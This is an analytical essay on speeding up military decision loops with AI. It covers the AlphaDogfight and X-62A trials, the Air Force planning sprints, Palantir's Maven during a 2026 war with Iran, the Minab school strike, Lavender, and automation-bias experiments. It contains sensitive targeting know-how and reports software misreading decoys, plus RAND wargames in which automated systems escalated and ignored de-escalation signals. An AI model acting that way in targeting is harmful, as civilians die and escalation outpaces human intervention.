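Jamming is one reason for armies to let software choose targets. Speed is another, and it applies even when every radio works. Air defences already fire by themselves when a missile is approaching too fast for a person to decide. The broader argument is that the side with the quicker loop gains an advantage over a thinking opponent in almost any kind of fighting. Since 2020 the US armed forces have tested software in dogfights and in planning, and the results support only part of that claim.

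### Two batteries with different clocks

In 2016 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) set out the argument in terms of the OODA loop. When two forces meet, the one that completes the loop sooner holds the initiative, and its opponent has to react. The advantage grows because the faster force answers each reaction before the slower one has finished making it, so the slower force falls further behind events. CRS applied this reasoning to individuals, tactics and strategy, and reported that some observers expect autonomous systems to gain a potentially insurmountable lead this way.

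Suppose two rocket batteries, Blue and Red, are hunting each other. In each cycle, a battery spots the enemy, works out what it has seen, chooses a target, fires, and drives to a new position. Blue takes 4 minutes per cycle and Red takes 10.

Blue and Red both start at minute 0. Blue fires at minutes 4 and 8, and both times Red is still where Blue last saw it. At minute 10 Red fires at the position it spotted at the start, but Blue left that position at minute 4, so Red hits an empty field even if its crew made no mistake.

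In an hour, Blue completes 15 cycles and Red completes 6. But Red's information is always ten minutes old when it fires, which is no worse at the end of the hour than at the beginning. A difference in speed doesn't create a snowball by itself. Blue's strikes also have to slow Red down, for example by destroying its radios. If each Red cycle takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, the hour looks like this:

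| Red's cycle | Length in minutes | Red fires at minute | Blue cycles in that time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Second | 12.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| Third | 14.4 | 36.4 | 3.6 |
| Fourth | 17.3 | 53.7 | 4.3 |

Red now fires four times in the hour instead of six, and each time its information is older.

The example also shows that some gains in speed have no effect. If Red cuts its cycle from ten minutes to six, it still misses, because Blue never stays anywhere for more than four. Red can't hit Blue until its cycle is under four minutes.

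### When the faster side misreads what it sees

Red now sets out a row of inflatable launchers, and Blue's software labels them as the real battery. By minute 20 Blue has fired five salvos at decoys, giving away its position each time. With a ten-minute cycle it would have made the mistake only twice. If the software counts each burning decoy as a destroyed launcher, the feedback reinforces the error and Blue keeps firing.

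If the software had mislabelled Blue's own supply lorries as targets, the battery would have fired just as quickly and killed the drivers before anyone could telephone to stop it. CRS adds that an army may copy one program across a whole fleet, so every weapon fails in the same way at once. Ten batteries with Blue's software could fire fifty salvos at the wrong objects in those twenty minutes.

Blue could instead use its lead to have an officer spend two minutes of every cycle checking whether the target gives off engine heat. Blue's cycle would grow from four minutes to six, still well under Red's ten, and Red would still fire at empty positions. Against an opponent with a five-minute cycle, the same check would make Blue the slower side. How much time a force can give to human judgement therefore depends on how far ahead it is, and a force that uses its whole lead to fire more shots gets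 no protection from decoys. This is consistent with Boyd's diagram, which has orientation at its centre.

### Software in a dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams entered. The winning program, from the small American company Heron Systems, then won all five simulated gun duels against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot.

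People cite this result more often than any other as evidence of the power of a faster loop, but the organisers gave the software its opponent's exact position and movement at every moment. A pilot in a real fight can lose an enemy in the sun or behind his own tail and then has to guess where the enemy is. The contest therefore didn't test observation, and it hardly tested orientation, since the only other aircraft was certain to be hostile. The software decided how to manoeuvre and when to shoot, so DARPA did delegate weapon release, though only for a simulated gun.

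Heron's program also took head-on shots that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, and it could not die if it misjudged one. The pilot saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft turn. Any of these differences could have contributed to the score. To measure the effect of speed alone, the organisers would have had to rerun the duels with the software slowed to a pilot's reaction time.

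DARPA and the Air Force next put such software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the final month it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. The two jets came within about 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but did not need to during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while the software flew it.

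The X-62A flights showed that software could handle close manoeuvres in real flight, which a simulator can't establish. They tested the deciding and acting stages of the loop, and neither aircraft fired a live weapon. Officials did not say which aircraft won, so the flights do not show whether the software's speed gave it an advantage.

Pilots also have to be willing to leave the software on. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot, convinced the assistant would endanger him, turned it off before it could help.

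The Air Force's uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft would put such software into regular service. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) pictures the two entrants, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A that October. Anduril called its first flight "semi-autonomous" because the aircraft followed its flight plan and set its own throttle without a person at the controls. In the Pentagon's directive, the term means that an operator has selected the target.

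The current design leaves the use of force to the pilot of the accompanying fighter. The software would run the loop of flying, adjusting every fraction of a second, while the pilot runs the slower loop of deciding whom to attack. This division gives up some speed, which makes sense if most of software's advantage in the air comes from handling the aircraft. AlphaDogfight didn't measure that advantage separately, because one program both flew and fired.

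### Software on a planning staff

The Air Force has published more about its planning trials, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which it holds in Las Vegas. Participants include battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices and that each sprint covers one. Software teams have two weeks to write a tool for it.

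In the first sprint, in spring 2025, battle managers played through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed that planning went seven times faster with the software, with no more mistakes than before. The order of the scenarios weakens that claim, because crews tend to be quicker the second time they meet a similar problem. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

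The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. The final demonstrations compared people alone with people who had the software, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

Reports differ widely on how much faster the software was. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that as 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came sixteen times faster. One airman said the process took about ten minutes without the software. The officials may have timed different things,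 such as the software's calculation or the whole task including the person's choice, but none of the accounts explains the difference. The sixteenfold figure is a better guide to how much sooner an attack could begin, though even that may leave out the time needed for approval.

The general also said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone about one plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud, where the sensor would have trouble detecting it. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder for a person to catch than absurd ones. Ohlund's team nevertheless found that the software made about as many errors as people did. About 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent.

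The number of options is a bigger problem than the error rate. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who divided the hour evenly would have three minutes per problem, enough to look at 18 options for ten seconds each. In practice she would rely on the software's ranking, and whoever wrote the ranking rules would have made much of the decision. DefenseScoop reports that the tools often showed reasons for their rankings, which helps her if she has time to read them.

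One use of the software had little to do with speed. A sergeant told the reporter that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed spy plane. The software could suggest a satellite instead, which would keep the plane's crew out of danger. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so the suggestion is more valuable to him, but he is also a poor judge of whether it would work.

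### The 97 per cent result

In the third sprint, in autumn 2025, people and software wrote complete courses of action, which set out who does what, when, and with what support. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

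| Trial | Time, people alone | Time, software | Usable plans, people | Usable plans, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sprint, July 2025 | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Errors about as common as the software's | About 70 per cent for one tool |
| Third sprint, autumn 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48 per cent | 97 per cent for the best tool |
| Combined trial, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one officer's estimate | Not published | Not published |

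The comparison was uneven because it set the best of several tools against a typical human result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several caveats, most of them from Ohlund himself. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot parts of it under pressure, but the software did not. However, the company behind the 97 per cent result had prepared the material by hand, cleaning up the spreadsheets and rewriting the text so that its program could use it. There would be no time for this preparation in a surprise attack.

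Henley notes that the simulation did not fully include the weather, so organisers announced some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. This matters because cloud was the general's example of what the software had overlooked in the second sprint. The higher score may reflect better software, or a test that included less of what had caused the trouble. The organisers said they watched for invented facts, a common failing of language models, and found none.

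Drafting a plan is also only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out. Suppose all 13 steps take a staff 100 minutes, including 19 for drafting. If software drafts the plan in one minute, drafting becomes 19 times faster, but the total time falls by only 18 per cent, to 82 minutes. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part described some of the results as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work.

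In May 2026 the Air Force tried to shorten more of the chain by joining three tools, each from a different team. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* says that the first tool recommends what could be done about a target, the second ranks the means of doing it, and the third adds the support that each option needs. A captain said that his team could finish five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. He was comparing his team's first attempts with its work after a week of practice, so the software doesn't account for all of the gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way.

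Linking the tools creates a new risk that their errors will compound. If each of the three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Nobody has published the chain's actual accuracy. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan would have to work backwards to find which tool went wrong.

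A much smaller test shows that faster answers can be less accurate. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) compares a language model with four Brazilian Air Force analysts on ten questions about doctrine. The model finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took between 15 and 42. The three slower analysts answered every question correctly, while the model and the fastest analyst each got eight right. The model ran in a quick-response mode, although the paper calls the slower standard mode essential for checking and verifying answers. Ten questions about doctrine are a poor guide to planning an attack, but planners will also have to choose between a quick answer and one that people can check.

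### Which stages the trials tested

| Trial | What the software did | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight | Decided and acted; the organisers supplied perfect observation | Delegated, with a simulated gun |
| X-62A | Decided how to manoeuvre and flew the aircraft | No live weapons |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | Flies the aircraft | Stays with the pilot in the current design |
| Second sprint | Ranked weapons for a known target (decide) | Not delegated |
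| Third sprint | Drafted plans (decide) | Not delegated |
| Combined trial, 2026 | Linked three steps, from possible actions to finished plans (orient and decide) | Not delegated |

None of these trials tested the whole OODA loop. The dogfights had an opponent, but observation was largely solved before they began, and the planning trials ended before anyone acted on a plan. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager prepares options, as a staff officer does for a general, but has no authority to order an attack in space or a cyberattack.

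The planning trials also measured how quickly staff produced plans, how many they produced and how many were usable. The second sprint's scenario had a Red and a Blue side, but the Air Force has not reported whether the side with the software won more often, which is the evidence needed to support the argument from speed. To get that evidence, the Air Force could give the tools to one side only, let both sides react to each other, and count targets destroyed, friendly losses and mistaken attacks.

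The Air Force may be moving that way. The next sprint took place in July 2026, according to a photograph in Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Ohlund says in the article that the sprint focused on game theory, the study of choices that depend on what an opponent will do, and that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". The article gives no figures for speed or usable plans.

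### Can software orient itself?

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, thinks enthusiasts for speed have misunderstood Boyd. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI can't reliably help people understand a strategic situation, let alone replace them. Observations mean little without the experience and context that orientation supplies. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but an enemy reacts and tries to do something new. A commander also has to weigh the purpose of the operation and the law and ethics of an attack, which Johnson regards as human tasks.

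He accepts that automation generally helps when information is good and the judgement required is precise and fairly predictable. AlphaDogfight met both conditions, and the third sprint's winning company worked hard to get good information, so their results are compatible with his argument. They do count against the wider version of it, that AI cannot even complement human understanding, because the software helped people most where they lacked knowledge of their own. But the problems were new only to the participants, since the briefing documents described every missile and jammer in advance. An enemy with an unknown jammer would have been a harder test.

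Johnson also argues that armed forces cannot keep the effects of automation at the tactical level. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. In such systems, people have little time to find a fault before it spreads. The linked planning tools have some of these features, since an error in the first tool carries into the second. On this view, a rule that limits software to small decisions is less safe than it seems, because several small decisions made in quick succession can commit a commander to a large one.

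### Whether speed is the right thing to measure

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, written for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Daniels (2021) worries that talk of "outpacing" the enemy's loop can suggest to planners that the enemy thinks as they do and sees what they see. Such talk also favours early action over well-timed action. A force may do better to wait until a convoy reaches a narrow bridge than to strike it at the first opportunity, even if its staff can finish planning in eight seconds.

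Daniels also doubts that a model of one pilot fighting another suits a whole campaign, in which many people work at different speeds. Boyd applied the model to armies, so extending it is not a mistake in itself. The difficulty is practical, since faster planning does not help a unit waiting for fuel. For the near term, Daniels recommends using AI for tasks such as maintenance, where armed forces have representative data and no enemy is trying to deceive the software.

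Michael Raska argues the opposite in a January 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He describes a future "super OODA loop" in which software speeds up every stage. The software would predict an enemy's next move from a constant flow of sensor data, update its assessment as enemy tactics change, and decide and act under rules that people set beforehand. He expects this within two decades. His examples are squadrons of uncrewed aircraft that manoeuvre before an enemy can respond, and the interception of hypersonic missiles.

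He answers the critics partly by pointing out that people have limits too. Commanders already receive more information than they can absorb, and they can misread a situation even when they take their time. The 48 per cent score supports him, despite its caveats, because it shows that trained people can plan badly when the problem is unfamiliar and time is short. Software that improved the quality of orientation as well as its speed would answer much of Johnson's objection.

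The commentary reports no trial of such a loop, however, and some of its examples support the argument better than others. Hypersonic missiles are a good case for automatic fire, for the same reason that Patriot needed it against ballistic missiles. Aircraft that search for an enemy have more time and many more kinds of objects to misread. Raska warns that an enemy could feed the software decoys or false data, and that it could mistake civilians for a threat. He wants safeguards and clear responsibility for errors, but human checks take time, and he doesn't say how much speed he would give up for them.

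### When both sides speed up

The argument from speed depends on one side being faster. If both sides automate, neither may gain a lasting lead, and both have less time to correct mistakes. In 2016, CRS reported the fear that an initial error could set off an automated response, the other side's systems could respond in turn, and a war could begin that neither government intended.

Suppose leaders need 20 minutes to find out about a border clash and telephone each other. If each military response takes an hour to prepare, the leaders can stop the exchange before the first reply. At ten seconds per response, the two sides could make a total of 120 moves in those 20 minutes.

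Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which machine speed led to quicker escalation and weakened deterrence. The machines also responded less well than people might have to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. A wargame can't show how often this would happen in reality, since its designers choose the rules, but it can identify a specific weakness. A ship that turns away may be retreating, repositioning or offering to de-escalate, and software needs a way to tell which.

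CRS also gives the counterargument that autonomous systems deliver ordinary weapons, and that it isn't clear why they should be more likely than frightened people to escalate by accident. Some writers doubt that governments would let large numbers of such weapons operate near each other with permission to fire. The comparison with frightened people is fair for the first mistake, as the *Vincennes* showed, but it doesn't address the loss of time to intervene. After a nervous captain fires once, other people still have hours to stop the next shot.

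The doubt about permission suggests that limiting what each side delegates is a more useful answer. If the software on two ships may only shoot down missiles that are about to hit them, a false alarm wastes some ammunition and may endanger a passing aircraft, but it doesn't start an exchange between the ships. It could start one if the captains also let the software fire back at whatever launched the missile.

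## Software that recommends targets to people

A rule about what a ship's software may shoot at does not cover software that only recommends targets. The gunner at the bridge used software of this kind, which labelled a vehicle "rocket launcher" and left her to decide whether to fire. Headquarters now use the same arrangement to choose hundreds of targets a day.

Software that recommends targets to people is a kind of decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition in which such a system's algorithms work on a complex problem and suggest solutions that a human expert can accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, route convoys, distribute supplies and decide which casualties to treat first. In targeting, the software does much of the observing and orienting, and a person formally decides.

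### Why the definitions leave it out

Most definitions of autonomous weapons require that the weapon select and engage targets by itself. Software that recommends targets to headquarters staff meets neither condition, because a person makes the selection and the software has no weapon to engage with. If an officer approves a set of coordinates and a cruise missile flies to them, the Pentagon's directive puts the missile in the same class whether analysts studied the site for a week or a program proposed it a minute earlier.

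One sensible reason for the omission is that radar displays, maps and intelligence files also influence what people attack, and a definition that covered all such tools would be useless for regulating weapons. An officer who can reject a recommendation also has control over the attack that nobody has once a Harpy is in flight.

But a system falls outside the definitions as long as a human makes the choice, whether that person investigates each recommendation or accepts them all unread. DiNapoli proposed his test of meaningful control partly to address this problem.

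### What Maven does at each stage

The best-documented system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone video frame by frame. Google, the first main contractor, let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts.

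Maven now covers far more than video. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a system that combines data from about 150 kinds of sensor and follows an attack from the first detection to the damage assessment. Put into the stages of the OODA loop, the work divides roughly like this:

| Stage | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and even social media posts | Choose what to collect and keep the records up to date |
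| Orient | Detects objects and movements, nominates targets and ranks them | Check the identification, if they have the time and the material |
| Decide | Matches weapons to the target and offers a commander options | Approve, change or reject |
| Act | Passes the order to the unit | Carry out the strike |
| Observe again | Helps assess the damage | Judge whether the attack worked and whom it harmed |

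Software that recommends targets sits at about Level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, well below any weapon that fires by itself. That level doesn't reflect how much of the work has moved from people to software. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which some 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 people can't repeat by hand what the 2,000 did, so they have to trust much of the software's work without checking it.

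Users can question Maven in ordinary English through Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon, did not prevent this use because a person approves each strike in Maven.

The Pentagon has expanded its use of the Maven Smart System quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a deputy under secretary as saying that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Merging systems makes a vital fact less likely to go unread, but it also means that an error in the shared record reaches every user.

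### What is known about the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites figures from US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, of 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly in September that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

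"Helped" could mean that Maven found a target, ranked it, suggested a weapon for it or only displayed it on a map. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many targets fall into each category. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. These statements support the claim that Maven played a part in choosing targets, but the size of that part is uncertain.

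The more specific claims come from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reproduces a passage about Maven's role that cites three people familiar with it. The passage says only that Maven was *helping* with targeting, but the site's own summary says it found and prioritised all 1,000 of the first day's targets.

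Palantir's technology chief, whose company sells the software, told Bloomberg TV that people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is more careful. It says that AI has been part of American targeting work for nearly a decade and that the scale and pace of the strikes are what is new.

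The number of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent considering a particular target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but planners could have prepared many of the strikes weeks ahead, and many people worked at once. If 50 officers had shared the first day's targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target.

The pace did not end the war either. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, according to Axios's sources, as cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven may have sped up every loop in the targeting process, but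 it was not built to assess whether destroying another hundred targets would change Iran's mind.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 people died, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November. The known findings come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, so the account below could change.

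The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

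Planners had little time. Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near a target, and none of their members reviewed the site.

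Some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them of outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Both accounts can be true, because the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this kind of over-reliance as a greater danger of military AI than the technology itself.

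After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. Someone familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The system could apparently have had this check before it was used in war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them.

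None of the reporting shows that software chose the school by itself. Admiral Cooper has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when, and nothing in the Minab accounts contradicts him. A staff working from paper files could also have bombed the school, because the false record was years old. Maven most likely contributed by moving that record from the database to a commander so quickly that fewer people had a chance to look at a recent photograph.

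A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the body behind it. The mission treated the state as the responsible party, regardless of which program had ranked the target.

### What people alleged about Lavender and Gospel

The argument over such software had begun two years earlier, with Israel's use of it in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described Gospel, which recommended buildings to strike, and Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent.

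If both figures are right, one officer could approve 180 people an hour, and about 18 of them would not be fighters. Confirming that the target is a man would catch only the mistakes that involved women.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Whatever the military called it, Lavender was recommending targets if officers worked down a list that software had sorted by suspicion.

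Kahn and colleagues also judge, in a footnote that relies on a later Washington Post investigation, that the reports of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

Suppose software gives everyone in a city a score from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 90, it lists 1,000 people, of whom 50 are not fighters. A commander then lowers the cut-off to 70, and the list grows to 3,000 people, of whom 450 are not fighters. Lowering the cut-off has tripled the share of errors, from 5% to 15%, and put nine times as many people on the list by mistake, even though the program is the same.

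The commander makes that choice in the slow loop, as the officer at the bridge did when he wrote his rule. If Kahn and colleagues are right, whoever set the cut-off is more at fault than the hurried reviewer. Outsiders can't settle this because the officers are anonymous and the army keeps its records secret.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

The suspicion in both cases is that people accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can weaken a user's meaningful control of a system even though she formally remains in control. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

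*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest military experiment on the subject. The experiment tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times. They then identified aircraft in ten rounds, with part of each aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

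After most answers, a "team member" gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer or keep it. This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn found, as they expected, that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Responses to AI advice also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, and people with perfect practice scores did so 18 per cent of the time.

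The differences are modest, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The result about skill may matter more for a targeting staff, because analysts who once studied images all day and now approve labels could lose the skill that made them hard to mislead.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

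| Result with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were misled less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helps but don't claim to have proved it. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers and had better practice scores, although the adjusted figures account for those scores.

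The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice, which it puts at nearly half the time. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). The 516 trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to switch.

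Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was not. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting a reassuring description, rather than showing the well-judged trust that Kahn and colleagues see in the result. Most users of a targeting system also have to rely on such a description.

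The experiment also covers only one kind of automation bias, in which a person accepts wrong advice. In the other kind, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. According to the officials, this happened at Minab, where staff assumed the record was sound because Maven had not flagged the site.

According to the official inquiry into the *Vincennes*, Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had no such identification to overrule. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who give the case as an example of the harm caused by algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected its output.

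### Annett and Giordano's five levels

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, think the trouble starts before anyone accepts or rejects anything. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, set out five levels of autonomy and say what happens to human judgment at each. In shortened form:

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
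| 1, assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the output |
| 2, advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes possible plans | Has the main authority but relies on the AI | Fewer options considered; bias from the start |
| 3, supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them within set bounds | Watches and can intervene | Passive monitoring |
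| 4, conditional | Selects and acts by itself within defined missions | Exercises authority earlier, in design and authorisation | Responsibility spread over many people |
| 5, high | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Has no oversight at the moment of action | Escalation; nobody clearly in command |

Maven belongs at Levels 1 and 2. The older engineering scales treat these levels as safe because the person still decides. Annett and Giordano argue that at Level 2 the ranking shapes what she sees before she starts to deliberate. She chooses freely, but from a list the software generated. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) concludes that asking a human to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process.

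In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano also warn that commanders may judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it. If the database lists a school as a military facility, the damage report may record a destroyed military facility. In Boyd's terms, the action no longer tests the hypothesis. Lewis, drawing on his work on civilian casualties, similarly argues that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine gave it.

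Annett and Giordano write that risk grows when human engagement weakens and not simply because autonomy increases, yet their table lists the dangers by level of autonomy. A Phalanx gun monitoring an empty sea would be at Level 3 or 4 and may be safer than a Level 2 system whose users approve a target every 20 seconds. They also cite the Pentagon's directive as requiring human involvement in every operational use of AI-based systems. The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to Maven, and it calls for appropriate human judgment, a looser requirement.

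Most importantly, they cite no study for their central claim, that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already demonstrated how machine-curated options narrow a decision before any human review. The aircraft experiments can't supply that evidence. Every participant gave an answer before hearing the advice, so the experiments measure whether advice changes a judgment that someone has already formed. A Maven user may see the recommendation first and never form her own judgment.

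### Whether better information improves judgment

Admiral Cooper holds the opposite view. He said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Annett and Giordano partly agree, accepting that autonomy can reduce mental overload and some human errors.

Some evidence supports Cooper's side. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at participants who had done badly in practice. Among those who knew little about AI, only about half of the changes prompted by AI advice were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most. In the Air Force's planning trials, software widened a sergeant's choice by reminding him of a satellite when he would have chosen a crewed spy plane out of habit.

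Human staff also narrow a general's choices. Staff officers discard most possible targets and bring the general a shortlist, but the general can ask them why a site is missing or how old a photograph is. Software that shows its sources and their dates allows the same questions, but the general loses that ability if the software shows only a ranked list.

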